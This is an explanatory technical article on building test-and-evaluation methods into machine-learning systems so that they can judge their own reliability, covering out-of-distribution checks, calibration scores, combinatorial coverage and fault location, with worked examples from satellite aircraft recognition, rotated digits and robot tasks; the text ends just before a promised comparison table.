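# Building test and evaluation methods into AI systems so that they can assess their own reliability

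## What external testers measure, and what it means to build the tests in

Test and evaluation (T&E) means systematically measuring a system's properties to decide whether it suits a purpose. Engineers do this for aircraft, weapons and software, usually from outside the system. A test team runs the system under chosen conditions, compares its outputs with the right answers, and records where it works and where it fails. Machine learning makes T&E harder because a learned system derives its behaviour from examples rather than rules written by a programmer, its inputs after delivery drift away from those examples, and no test team can monitor every copy in use.

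One response is to build some of the testers' methods into the system. Self-evaluation here means a system's assessment of its own reliability, whether by the model itself or by another part of the system. Examples include an alarm for unfamiliar inputs, a confidence figure attached to an answer, and a refusal to answer. Researchers often classify this as metacognition, a psychology term for monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.

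### An aircraft-recognition model under test

Before an agency relies on a model that finds aircraft in satellite images and labels them by type, testers have to ask what the agency wants it for. *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* (Turri, Dzombak and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a detector that looks for vehicles from overhead. On a short reconnaissance mission, false alarms do the most harm because they swamp a user who has little time, while in long-term surveillance a missed vehicle is the greater worry. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, doesn't distinguish between these two errors. Testers therefore also report precision (the share of reported aircraft that are really there) and recall (the share of the aircraft really there that the model reports), and which matters more depends on the mission.

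Each of these figures holds only for the conditions under which the testers obtained it. A system's operating envelope is the range of conditions in which testers know it performs well. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) gives an example from aviation, a flight envelope drawn as a region on a chart of altitude against airspeed. The region is an irregular hexagon rather than a rectangle, so the permitted speeds depend on the altitude, and separate lists of permitted altitudes and speeds would not describe it.

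For an image model, testers don't know at the start which axes the chart needs. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, a short workshop paper by Lanus and Freeman from May 2025, describes a way to find them. Testers build a test set that contains every combination of the conditions they suspect matter. They then train the model from scratch many times, each time withholding one combination from the training data, and check whether performance differs on the withheld combination. On a set of satellite images with labelled aircraft, image resolution, biome and hour of day affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and the satellite's maximum angle from the vertical affected neither. An envelope for that model therefore needs axes for resolution, biome, hour of day and season, but probably not for viewing angle.

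An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution from the training data. If the training images show desert airfields at noon, a snow-covered airfield at dusk is such an input. Models can get OOD inputs right and make plenty of mistakes on familiar ones, so unfamiliarity and error need separate measurements. A shift in distribution also may not show in any single image. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes medical imaging systems trained at a university hospital and then installed in a hospital with a very different mix of patients. Rare cases become common there, and because learning tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, the error rate rises. For the aircraft model, the equivalent would be a new site full of helicopters when training had included only a few, and a check that looks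 at one image at a time could pass every image from that site.

Fault analysis has to establish whether the model failed, how badly, and why. Fault location is the search for the component or combination of conditions responsible. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018), a paper from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, describes many possible causes. Once testers have ruled out the sensor hardware and signal processing, the problem may lie in perception, reasoning or the choice of action, and within each of these it may be a coding error, an inadequate algorithm or bad training data. Suppose the aircraft model misses bombers on snow. The camera may be at fault, the training set may have contained no bombers on snow, or the model may have learned to treat dark tarmac as evidence of an aircraft. The National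 Academies describe a real mistake of this last kind, in a system that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow behind the bears.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim that a system is reliable is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a stated operating envelope and documented evidence, and that the evidence counts only while conditions stay materially the same. Self-evaluation is attractive because someone or something has to notice when those conditions change.

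### The proposal to move the measurements inside

Lanus and Freeman suggest that the testers' methods could do this job from inside the AI system. They say one difference between T&E and machine metacognition is where the record of how well the system performs under different conditions is kept. If a human operator holds that record and overrides the recogniser when an image falls outside the envelope, the record is external. If a part of the AI system holds the same record, runs the same comparison and disengages the recogniser, it is internal. The metrics can be identical in both cases. Lanus and Freeman name OOD detection and the measurement of performance for fault analysis as candidates for building into the system, and their own speciality, combinatorial testing, as a source of tools. Combinatorial testing checks how many of the possible combinations of conditions a dataset contains.

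They propose this as future work and report no built system. They say combinatorial testing has so far been an external method for AI, used mostly before deployment, and they planned to use feedback from the workshop to find where it could be built into AI systems.

Haugh and colleagues had already written about the general idea in 2018. They used "cognitive instrumentation" to mean any measurement of the internal states of the software that makes a system autonomous, and compared it to reading temperature or voltage in hardware. They observed that such measurements may serve only the testers or may be built into the design as runtime monitors, components that check a system while it operates. They also warned that if a system reports on itself, testers must verify the reporting too, which again requires them to examine the system's internals. Lanus and Freeman do not dwell on this problem.

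External testing also differs from self-evaluation in that testers have labels. A person has marked which objects in the image are aircraft, so testers can calculate precision and recall by comparing the model's detections with those marks. The agency wanted a model because nobody has marked the images in the field. Lanus and Freeman mention this shortage of "ground truth" as a risk for testing in general, but it is a bigger problem for self-evaluation. Without labels, a system cannot compute its accuracy. It can at best predict it from something it can measure, such as how unusual an input is.

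As for where self-monitoring belongs among other safety measures, Lanus and Freeman rely on a scheme of four strategies from Bonnie Johnson of the US Naval Postgraduate School. Johnson (2022), in *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids*, sorts them as follows:

- Inherently safe design removes sources of uncertainty in development, for example by making the model interpretable and by eliminating variables that have no causal role.
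- Safety reserves add margin, chiefly through validation of the training data and enough time for training and testing.
- Safe fail keeps the system safe when it does fail in operation. Metacognition goes here: the system recognises an uncertain prediction or a possible failure, alerts the operators and reverts to manual control.
- Procedural safeguards are measures outside the design, such as audits, training and posted warnings.

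Lanus and Freeman think T&E has methods for all of these except inherently safe design, which they call potentially intractable for systems that operate in the real world. Self-evaluation is narrower. In Johnson's scheme it is a way of failing safely, and it requires a safe state to fall back to. The aircraft recogniser has one because an analyst can look at the picture.

### The metacognitive loop

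Lanus and Freeman take their outline of a self-monitoring system from the metacognitive loop, a plug-in component for other programs. Schmill, Oates and colleagues, who designed the loop, describe it in *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems* (2008). They started from the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a driverless-vehicle race in which each of the fifteen entrants met a situation it was unprepared for. One robot hit a chain-link fence and stayed there, wheels spinning. Comparing its actual motion with an expectation of forward motion would have been enough to raise an alarm. The loop generalises this into three phases, called note, assess and guide.

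In the note phase, the host program declares its expectations and the loop compares them with what happens. The worked example from 2008 is a learning program that moves around a small grid to find a reward. When it steps into the rewarded square, it expects one coordinate to fall by one, the other to stay the same, and a reward to arrive. If somebody has moved the reward, the coordinates change as expected but no reward arrives, so the loop registers a violation. For the aircraft model, two of the testers' products could supply the expectations. Performance figures from across the envelope would give the expected performance under given conditions, and a description of the training inputs would give a standard for judging whether a new image is unfamiliar.

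In the assess phase, the loop estimates how serious the anomaly is and what probably caused it. It uses a Bayesian network, a graph of linked hypotheses whose probabilities change as evidence comes in. A missing reward, for example, raises the probability that a sensor is broken and the probability that the predictive model is outdated. Earlier versions of the loop went directly from symptom to remedy. Schmill and colleagues inserted a layer of failure types between them because one symptom may have several causes, and some causes only become plausible when several symptoms occur together. Testers have two tools for this phase. Correlations between conditions and performance let them estimate severity. If recall is known to drop at coarse resolution, for example, they can estimate roughly how much recall a coarse image will lose. Fault location addresses the cause, but it is less ready for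 use. Lanus and Freeman know of no case in which anyone has applied combinatorial fault location methods to an AI system.

In the guide phase, the loop picks a response by weighing the resources each one needs against the probability that it will correct the anomaly. In the grid, the options include faster learning, more exploration, or discarding the learned values and starting again. The loop then keeps monitoring, and if the violation recurs, it lowers its estimate of the probability that the response works, recomputes, and recommends the next one, which may be to ask for help or give up. Testers can contribute their usual practice of testing again after a repair. For the aircraft model, the response might be to pass snowy images to an analyst, collect and label some of them, retrain, and test again on snow before the model resumes the work.

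Some experimental evidence supports the loop. *The Metacognitive Loop* (Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues, 2010) summarises a study in which standard learning programs took 10,000 actions in an eight-by-eight grid with rewards in two corners. The experimenters then abruptly changed the values of the rewards. A simple monitor, which made the program relearn everything after a fixed number of violated expectations, clearly beat the unmonitored programs when the change was large. A monitor that chose between doing nothing, adjusting the learning settings and relearning did better overall, but somewhat worse than the unmonitored programs after medium-sized changes.

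These results carry over only partly to the aircraft model. The grid program had ground truth in whether it received its reward, but a recogniser that labels a tanker as a bomber gets no such signal. Its note phase has to rely on substitutes, such as how unusual the image is or a score from inside the network, and somebody with labelled data must first show that the substitute correlates with error. Schmill and colleagues also conceded that a programmer could easily have anticipated and hard-coded all of the loop's reasoning in the grid, and that a monitor may make matters worse if it intervenes while the underlying program is working properly.

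### Three places for a test

Proposals for self-evaluation differ a good deal in where they put the test, which affects what the test can detect and how an outsider can check it.

The metacognitive loop is a separate module with its own code that exchanges data with the host model through a defined interface. The host sends its expectations, sensor readings and internal state, and the loop returns corrections, which can include resetting what the host has learned. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026), a survey of recent work, lists several similar modern methods: auxiliary models trained to predict the main model's errors, alternative models for the same task whose disagreement signals a problem, critique models that comment on another model's output in ordinary language, and checks of the output for logical consistency. The monitors that check an aircraft's vision network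 in flight are also separate modules. Testers can examine such a module on its own, but one that learned from the same data as the model may well have the same gaps, and any learned module will make mistakes. The National Academies note that when a vehicle uses machine learning to detect whether it is still inside its permitted conditions, the detector's own errors can threaten safety.

A test can also be a score read from the model's internals. An image classifier computes a confidence value for every class it was trained to recognize, but typically shows the user only the highest-scoring class. A test can use all of these values, as well as the activations, which are the numbers that pass between the layers of the network. This takes little extra computing and draws directly on the computation that produced the answer, but it is subject to the same limits as that computation. The National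 Academies explain that a network learns to represent only what its training task requires, so when an object is new in some respect that never varied in training, the network's internal values may look entirely ordinary.

Finally, developers can train the model to assess itself by stating a probability, declining to answer or grading its own work. The model produces these verdicts in the same way as its answers. Pan and colleagues want reliability statistics to count abstention as a success when a system detects an unsupported chain of reasoning and hands the case to a human. The warning from Haugh and colleagues applies most strongly here, because the statement "I am 80 per cent sure" is also an output of the system under test and may be wrong like any other.

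Many practical designs cross these divisions, for example by reading a score from the network's internals and feeding it to a separate module. The divisions still matter when verifying the test itself, because a separate module has its own inputs and outputs and can be tested alone, unlike a behaviour trained into the model.

### Scoring a self-assessment

Whether a test is external or built in, it often produces a number between 0 and 1 for each prediction, meant to be the chance that the prediction is right. Testers with labelled data can score those numbers. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues (2026) use measures of two separate properties and one measure that combines them.

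Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency of success: of all predictions made at 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the N predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights according to the number of predictions in the bin, n(b):

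ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × | accuracy(b) − mean confidence(b) |

Zero is perfect. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the confidence c and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (c − y)²

Lower is better again. It is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that the expected score is best when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right, so exaggeration does not pay. (Some authors, including those of *Defining AI Agents* (2026), subtract both quantities from 1 so that higher is better.)

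Discrimination is how well a score ranks successes above failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose the aircraft model labels 200 images. It gives 100 of its labels a confidence of 0.8, and 60 of these are right. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.6, and 55 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05, and each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125. For the Brier score, a right answer at 0.8 contributes 0.04 and a wrong one 0.64, for a total of 60 × 0.04 + 40 × 0.64 = 28. At 0.6 the contributions are 0.16 and 0.36, for a total of 55 × 0.16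 + 45 × 0.36 = 25. The Brier score is the average over all 200 predictions, (28 + 25) / 200 = 0.265.

The model is overconfident, but this is easy to correct. Changing its confidence scores from 0.8 to 0.6 and from 0.6 to 0.55 reduces the ECE to zero. The ranking of the predictions stays the same, so the AUROC is about 0.526 before and after. The 115 right and 85 wrong predictions form 9,775 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. The right prediction has the higher confidence in 2,700 pairs, and the two tie in 4,875, which count as half. The table compares the original and relabelled scores with two other sets of scores that the model might have given the same 200 labels.

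| Confidence attached to the 200 labels | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6, as above | 0.125 | 0.2650 | 0.526 |
| The same, recalibrated to 0.6 and 0.55 | 0 | 0.2438 | 0.526 |
| 0.575 for every label | 0 | 0.2444 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 for every right label, 0.85 for every wrong one | 0.390 | 0.3085 | 1.000 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated, because 115 of the 200 labels (57.5 per cent) are correct, but it is useless for telling good labels from bad. If the agency has an analyst check some of the images, any threshold on the constant score sends the analyst either all of them or none. With the recalibrated score, the analyst gets the 100 less confident labels and finds 45 of the 85 errors, when a random hundred would have contained about 42. The inflated score in the bottom row has the worst calibration and the worst Brier score in the table, yet a threshold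 of 0.9 would pick out exactly the 85 errors. A user who read its values as probabilities would still be badly misled, because it gives 85 per cent confidence to labels that are always wrong.

How well a system must distinguish real errors from false alarms depends on what happens after it raises a flag. Shakarian describes a system for turning mathematics problems into equations in which fewer than half of the flagged errors were real (a precision of 0.488). The system still reached an overall accuracy of 0.877, because a flag only triggered a call to a more powerful language model. A false alarm there leads to one extra call, whereas in the reconnaissance case it takes up the attention of a person who has very little to spare.

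## Checking inputs against the combinations seen in training

One of the simplest tests to build into an AI system compares the conditions in each new input with a record of those in the system's training data, and flags the input if they are unfamiliar. The hard part is deciding how much has to match. If each condition only has to appear somewhere in the record, an image of a bomber on snow passes once training has included one bomber and one snowfield, even in separate images. Requiring the whole image to match would reject almost every input, because images hardly ever repeat. Combinatorial testing instead checks small groups of conditions, usually pairs.

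The method comes from software testing. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, describes the method's main assumption that most failures need only a few conditions to coincide. In *Assured Autonomy*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Kuhn gives the example of a vehicle camera that missed a white truck against a bright sky. The truck's color or the bright sky alone might have been harmless.

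### Counting combinations

A tester begins by listing the factors that describe an input and the values each factor can take. The values have to be discrete, so the tester cuts a continuous factor such as brightness into bins. A t-way combination is one value for each of t factors. "Snow at dusk" is a two-way combination, or pair. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the t-way combinatorial coverage of a dataset D as

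CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

Here Dₜ is the set of t-way combinations that appear in D, Uₜ is the set of all valid t-way combinations, and the bars mean the number of members in a set. If there are k factors with v values each, and every combination is valid, Uₜ has C(k, t) × vᵗ members, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors out of k.

Lanus and Freeman illustrate this with four animals and three yes-or-no features.

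| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | no | yes | ocean |
| Wolf | yes | yes | woods |
| Otter | yes | yes | ocean |
| Owl | no | no | woods |

Each of the three ways to choose two features has four possible pairs of values, which makes 12 pairs. The table contains 10 of them. It has no animal that has hair and lays eggs, and none that lays eggs and lives in the ocean. Its two-way combinatorial coverage is therefore 10/12, or about 0.83. Coverage depends heavily on t. It is 1 for t = 1, because all six single values appear, but 0.5 for t = 3, because only four of the eight possible triples appear.

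To compare two datasets, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced set-difference combinatorial coverage. For datasets A and B it is

SDCCₜ(A ∖ B) = |Aₜ ∖ Bₜ| / |Aₜ|

The numerator is the number of combinations that appear in A but not in B. A value of 0 means that B contains every combination in A, and 1 means that it contains none of them. The order of A and B matters because a large dataset may contain every combination in a small one, which gives 0 when A is the small dataset and a high value when A is the large one.

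### From a dataset measure to an onboard check

This measure becomes a self-check when A is a single new input and B is the training data. Suppose the animal classifier receives an animal that has hair, lays eggs and lives in the ocean. This input contains three pairs of feature values. The training data includes hair with ocean, from the otter, but not hair with egg-laying or egg-laying with ocean. The set difference is therefore 2/3, and the system flags the input. It can also list the missing pairs, which gives an analyst more information than the score alone. No known animal fits this description, so the analyst might first suspect the source of the feature values.

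A sea turtle has no hair, lays eggs and lives in the ocean. One of its three pairs is new, so it scores 1/3. A deer has the same three values as the wolf, so it scores 0 and passes the check, although the classifier has no category for deer and will probably label it a wolf. An adder, a hairless woodland snake that bears live young, also scores 0 because the orca, the owl and the wolf each supply one of its pairs. At t = 3, the adder's only triple is new, so it scores 1.

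Raising t, the number of factors in each combination, makes the check stricter, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twelve factors with three values each have 594 pairs and 5,940 triples, and a training set will lack many of the triples just by chance.

Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in slides with the same title as the paper by Cody and colleagues, sketch how an operator might use such a record. In their example, a model was trained on desert images and the next mission is in the Arctic. The operator uses the model if its training data cover the new conditions well enough, or switches to another model if that model's data cover them better. If the gaps lie in specific areas, the system alerts a human when operating in those areas, and the team collects data to fill the gaps.

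### Aircraft in two halves of California

In a 2021 study, Lanus and colleagues used the set difference to explain a puzzling result from models trained to decide whether a satellite image contained an aircraft. A model trained on images from Southern California did worse on images from Northern California, but a model trained on the northern images did not do worse on the southern ones, even though it had only about half as many images to learn from. Kuhn reports that there were 21,151 southern images and 10,849 northern ones, each with 12 features whose values were divided into three bins of equal width.

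Differences in pair coverage may explain this. According to the slides by Lanus and colleagues, the northern images contained 93 per cent of the 594 possible pairs and the southern images 83 per cent. About 2 per cent of the southern pairs (roughly 10) were missing from the north, while 12 per cent of the northern pairs (roughly 65) were missing from the south. The southern model had more training images but encountered more unfamiliar combinations when tested on northern images.

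This is one comparison between two datasets, and a measure unrelated to performance would have had an even chance of pointing in the right direction. The comparison also describes whole datasets, whereas an onboard check has to judge individual images. The California figures don't show whether the images with unfamiliar pairs were the ones the southern model got wrong.

### Rotated digits

Cody and colleagues tested that link using MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and then gave it 10,000 images at each of six angles of rotation. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether the digit has a closed loop, the density of the ink, and a region assigned using an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. To assign the regions, they divided a two-dimensional map of the compressed images into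 25 squares and recorded which square each image fell in.

Each image has four factors, which form six pairs. Cody and colleagues counted an image as uncovered if at least one of its pairs was missing from the upright training digits. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts and rounded accuracies, gives the share of all the network's errors that fell on uncovered images and that an onboard flag would therefore have found.

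| Rotation | Uncovered images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images | Share of errors on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 1.6% | 0.96 | 0.81 | 7% |
| 30° | 3.8% | 0.76 | 0.51 | 7% |
| 45° | 16.8% | 0.49 | 0.18 | 25% |
| 60° | 21.3% | 0.31 | 0.10 | 26% |
| 75° | 25.5% | 0.24 | 0.09 | 29% |
| 90° | 31.5% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 35% |

The network did much worse on uncovered images at every angle, so an unfamiliar pair is a sign that an error is more likely. But the check is poor at catching errors. At 45 degrees, it would have passed 8,317 images, about half of which the network got wrong. At 90 degrees, it would have flagged about 32 per cent of the images and caught 35 per cent of the errors, hardly better than flagging images at random.

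A deployed system couldn't run this check as it stands, either. The digit is what the network is supposed to find, and the closed loop follows from the digit. Without those two factors, only one of the six pairs remains, ink density with autoencoder region. The system could use the network's own answer in place of the digit, but it would then be testing whether that answer fits the rest of the image, which might be useful but isn't what Cody and colleagues measured.

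Another difficulty is that an onboard check calculates the set difference in a direction that may not track accuracy. Cody and colleagues found that the share of training combinations missing from the rotated images rose steadily, from 0.04 at 15 degrees to 0.28 at 90 degrees, while accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.17. The share of rotated combinations missing from training, which is what an onboard check calculates, varied between 0.05 and 0.10 with no trend. The first share is meaningless for a single image, because one image lacks nearly every combination in the training set. A system could calculate it over its last few thousand inputs to detect a shift in conditions, but it would then need some way to ignore harmless gaps, such as the absence of winter scenes in July.

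The same experiments are also relevant to repair, where a system would use its gaps to request new training data. Lanus and Freeman cite a study in which retraining on a few images from the new region, chosen by set difference, raised accuracy more than retraining on the same number of random ones. But when Cody and colleagues retrained the upright-digit network on uncovered images alone, it did not improve, and mixing uncovered images into a random sample made the sample less effective. Sampling from the autoencoder regions that contained uncovered images did help. They attribute this to uncovered images being scattered edge cases, so that fitting them makes the network worse elsewhere. A system that requests data should therefore probably request examples from around a gap as well as the missing pair.

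### The objection that most combinations are unnatural

In 2019 Li and colleagues criticized an earlier combinatorial method, which scored test sets by counting combinations of activity among a network's neurons. According to Cody and colleagues, they argued that the vast majority of possible combinations correspond to adversarial inputs, which are contrived to fool the network, and that natural inputs occupy a tiny part of the space. Testers could therefore raise a test suite's score by adding inputs that no user will ever supply. Li and colleagues also reported no correlation, on natural inputs, between a test set's score and the number of misclassified inputs.

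Cody and colleagues reply that the set difference avoids the first problem because it compares two real datasets and ignores combinations that appear in neither. This seems right, and it also applies to an onboard check, which only looks at combinations that occur in actual inputs. Their answer to the second point is less convincing. They offer the rotated digits as a counterexample, arguing that measuring the data directly is equivalent to measuring the network's input layer. But they also say that the correlation vanished without the autoencoder region, the only one of their four factors that changes much with rotation. Their result shows that the set difference can track error when someone has chosen a factor that captures the relevant change.

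This points to a wider complaint that the usefulness of these measures depends on the dataset. In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, Cody and Freeman (2023) tried to reduce this dependence by learning better factors. They used metric learning, which transforms the data so that examples of different classes lie further apart. They applied three such methods to six public datasets, cut each transformed feature into five bins, and trained three kinds of classifier. They then calculated the share of training combinations missing from the correctly classified test items and the share missing from the misclassified ones, and used the difference between the two to measure success.

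Cody and Freeman compared the best of the three metric learning methods with the original features on each dataset, for t = 2, 3 and 4. Metric learning made the gap larger in 10 of the 18 cases, left it the same in five and made it smaller in three. Those three cases were all from a dataset describing grains of rice. They concede that "significant dataset-dependence remains".

Even this result is open to doubt, because the metric-learning methods used class labels, which a deployed system doesn't have for its inputs, and the researchers fitted them to all the available data, including the test items. The measure of success is also sensitive to group size, because a small group of items will lack more of the training combinations than a large group, whatever the items are. If a classifier is right 90 per cent of the time, its misclassified group is one-ninth the size of its correctly classified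 group, and Cody and Freeman describe no correction for this. Two of their findings are consistent with an effect of group size. The gap grew with the classifier's accuracy, and it nearly vanished only for a classifier that was right 48 per cent of the time, whose two groups were almost equal in size. Group size can't by itself explain why metric learning widened the gap, since the groups were the same before and after the transformation, but it does weaken the claim that the set difference predicts error across all six datasets.

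### Choosing the factors and counting the examples

Factors can also come from metadata recorded with an image, such as the time and place. Lanus and Freeman warn that omitting a relevant factor or including an irrelevant one can make the results misleading. In the 2024 satellite-image study, the experimenters tried to select factors experimentally by withholding one combination at a time from training. They kept the training set size and other settings constant, so any drop in performance on images with the withheld combination was likely due to its absence.

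The slides by Lanus and colleagues give the p-values, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the factor had no effect. For biome they were 0.0002 for precision and 0.0007 for recall, and for hour of day 0.0029 and 0.0011. The evidence for image resolution was weaker (0.0296 and 0.0237), and season fell below the usual threshold of 0.05 only for recall (0.0383). The researchers ran ten such tests on precision and recall. Ten independent tests of irrelevant factors would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 40 per cent of the time. Under the standard correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, only biome and hour of day remain significant. An onboard record for this model should certainly include those two, but the evidence for including season is weak.

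Even with well-chosen factors, the basic measure records only whether a combination is present. A single training image of an aircraft on snow at dusk counts as much as a thousand, although a network learns very little from one example. Lanus and Freeman acknowledge this and say that measures of frequency need more work before they can support a self-monitoring system. NIST researchers have proposed some. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, points to measures that compare how often a combination appears inside and outside a class. DataEval, a software library for checking datasets, instead represents each image as a list of numbers and by default requires 20 training examples near a point before it treats the point as covered. An onboard record could similarly store a count for each pair and flag any pair with fewer than 20 examples.

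### Do pairs predict where a model generalises?

The best evidence that pairs matter comes from robots. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies, the networks that turn observations and instructions into movements, to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons. This makes 64 possible tasks and 48 pairs. They trained policies on different subsets of the tasks, always including every object, container and button at least once, and tested them on the rest.

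For each untrained task, Wang and colleagues counted how many of its three pairs had appeared in training, as the onboard check does. Among policies trained on the same number of tasks, success generally rose with the number of familiar pairs, most clearly when there were 12 or fewer training tasks. They then picked 16 tasks that together contained each of the 48 pairs exactly once. A policy trained on these had a success rate of 78.2 per cent on the other 48 tasks, compared with 78.6 per cent for training on all 64.

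In another experiment, a policy trained on only four tasks, which shared no object, container or button, succeeded on 0.4 per cent of new tasks. Adding one further demonstration of each of the 64 tasks raised this to 54.7 per cent. The original policy had apparently learned the movements but could not select the right ones for an unfamiliar instruction.

Pairs were enough here because the three parts of the task were independent. In a second set of tasks, the robot had to put two objects into different containers, but the instruction did not name the first container, so the right first move depended on a later part of the instruction. Policies trained on more pairs of first object and second container succeeded more often and put both objects into the same container less often. Wang and colleagues conclude that training has to cover the combinations on which the right action depends, and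 expect longer tasks to need groups larger than pairs.

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images by damaging the image, the question or both, with five kinds of damage to each at four levels of severity. Two small Qwen models answered some of the questions correctly under every kind of damage to the image alone and to the text alone. They still got between 26 and 29 per cent of those questions wrong under some combination of the two.

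Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 tests per question. Test sets containing every pair of values found 53 to 57 per cent of the vulnerable questions. Testing the most severe damage first found 65 to 68 per cent, and using an order learned from other models' failures found about 80 per cent. Many failures required a particular combination of four factors: the kind and severity of image damage and the kind and severity of text damage. A system using an onboard record of pairs would have classed such an input as familiar.

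### Finding which combination is to blame

A flag shows only that an input is unusual, whereas fault location aims to identify which combination causes a failure. Testers usually start with a covering array, a set of tests in which every t-way combination appears at least once. For three two-valued features, four well-chosen tests can cover all 12 pairs of values. Sea turtle, adder, echidna (a furred woodland animal that lays eggs) and otter do so, while orca, wolf, otter and owl cover only 10. Lanus and Freeman note that for a given t and number of values per feature, the number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

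The next table applies the same four-test pattern to an imaginary aircraft recogniser.

| Test | Ground | Hour | Resolution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | snow | dusk | coarse | fail |
| 2 | snow | noon | fine | pass |
| 3 | desert | dusk | fine | pass |
| 4 | desert | noon | coarse | pass |

The failure of test 1 shows that a fault exists, and any of the three pairs that appear only in that test could be the cause. If the tester adds a coarse image of the desert at dusk and the model passes, the tester can rule out dusk with coarse resolution. Snow with dusk and snow with coarse resolution are still possible causes, and no analysis of the existing results can tell them apart because they have only appeared together, in the test that failed. The tester needs an image with only one of these pairs, such as a fine image of snow at dusk. If the model fails, snow with dusk is the likely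 cause. If it passes, the remaining possible causes are snow with coarse resolution and the combination of all three conditions.

Adaptive testing chooses each test based on earlier results. A locating array is a set of tests fixed in advance, with enough tests for each possible faulty combination to produce its own pattern of failures. Adding three tests to the four above (desert, dusk, coarse; snow, dusk, fine; snow, noon, coarse) puts each of the 12 pairs in a different set of tests, so if a single pair causes the failures, their pattern identifies it. With so few factors, this takes seven of the eight possible tests, so the method is only worthwhile when there are many more factors.

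Learned models make this harder because they rarely fail every time. A recogniser might miss a third of the aircraft on snow at dusk and a tenth elsewhere, so each row of the table needs a batch of labelled images, and each result becomes a comparison of error rates. An onboard system also can't produce the conditions it needs to test, such as snow at dusk. Fault location therefore seems better suited to testers before delivery, who could store the results in the system for later use. Wan and Wang created the damage themselves, so they could locate weak points by running all 400 combinations on every question. Both Qwen models had their highest failure rate on blurred images paired with questions containing adjacent-key typos.

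### Where the metadata comes from at runtime

All these checks assume that the system has the values of the factors for each new input. For the robots, the object, container and button are given in the instruction. For satellite images, the time, resolution and viewing angle can come from the satellite's records, the season from the date, and the biome from a map. Snow, haze and cloud are harder to determine because a person or a program has to examine the image.

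In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They defined its operating envelope by the aircraft's position and attitude, clear daylight and good weather. The dataset had no record of the weather, so their monitor could check only position and attitude, which they assumed GPS and inertial sensors would supply. When they added artificial fog, blur and noise to the test images, position and attitude stayed the same, so the monitor could not detect the damage.

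A monitor can calculate some factors directly from the pixels. Dario and colleagues added a second monitor that measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges, and compares each value with its range in the training data. These measurements need no labels or additional model, but they don't identify snow.

To check an input against the combinations seen in training, the system needs a second perception model that recognises the conditions in each image, and this model will make mistakes of its own. If it had to identify 12 factors and got each one right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 12 right for only 54 per cent of images. Each wrong value affects 11 of an image's 66 pairs of factors. Some of these mistakes would raise false alarms, which take up an analyst's time. The more dangerous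 ones make an unfamiliar input look familiar. If the second model learned from the same desert images as the recogniser, it may well label snow as pale sand, and the system will then record a combination that training covered thoroughly.

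## Out-of-distribution scores read from a classifier

A monitor that reads its score from the classifier itself doesn't need a second perception model, and nobody has to list or recognise conditions such as snow. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score of this kind in 2016, and researchers have since published hundreds of papers on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the approach is misconceived, because doubt about which known class an image belongs to is different from doubt about whether it belongs to any of them.

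### Four ways to score an image

A classifier works in two stages. Its earlier layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers called features. Its last layer turns the features into one number per class, called a logit, and a higher logit means more support for that class. The softmax function then converts the logits f₁ to f_K into positive values that add up to 1:

softmax(k) = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_c)

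The first score is the largest of these values, the maximum softmax probability. The monitor flags an image if this score is low, on the assumption that a classifier spreads its probability over several classes when an image is unfamiliar.

The energy score, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, leaves out the division:

E = T × log Σ exp(f_c / T)

T is a constant called the temperature. With T = 1, the score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials, or log-sum-exp. The monitor again flags low values. The table compares the two scores for a classifier with three classes.

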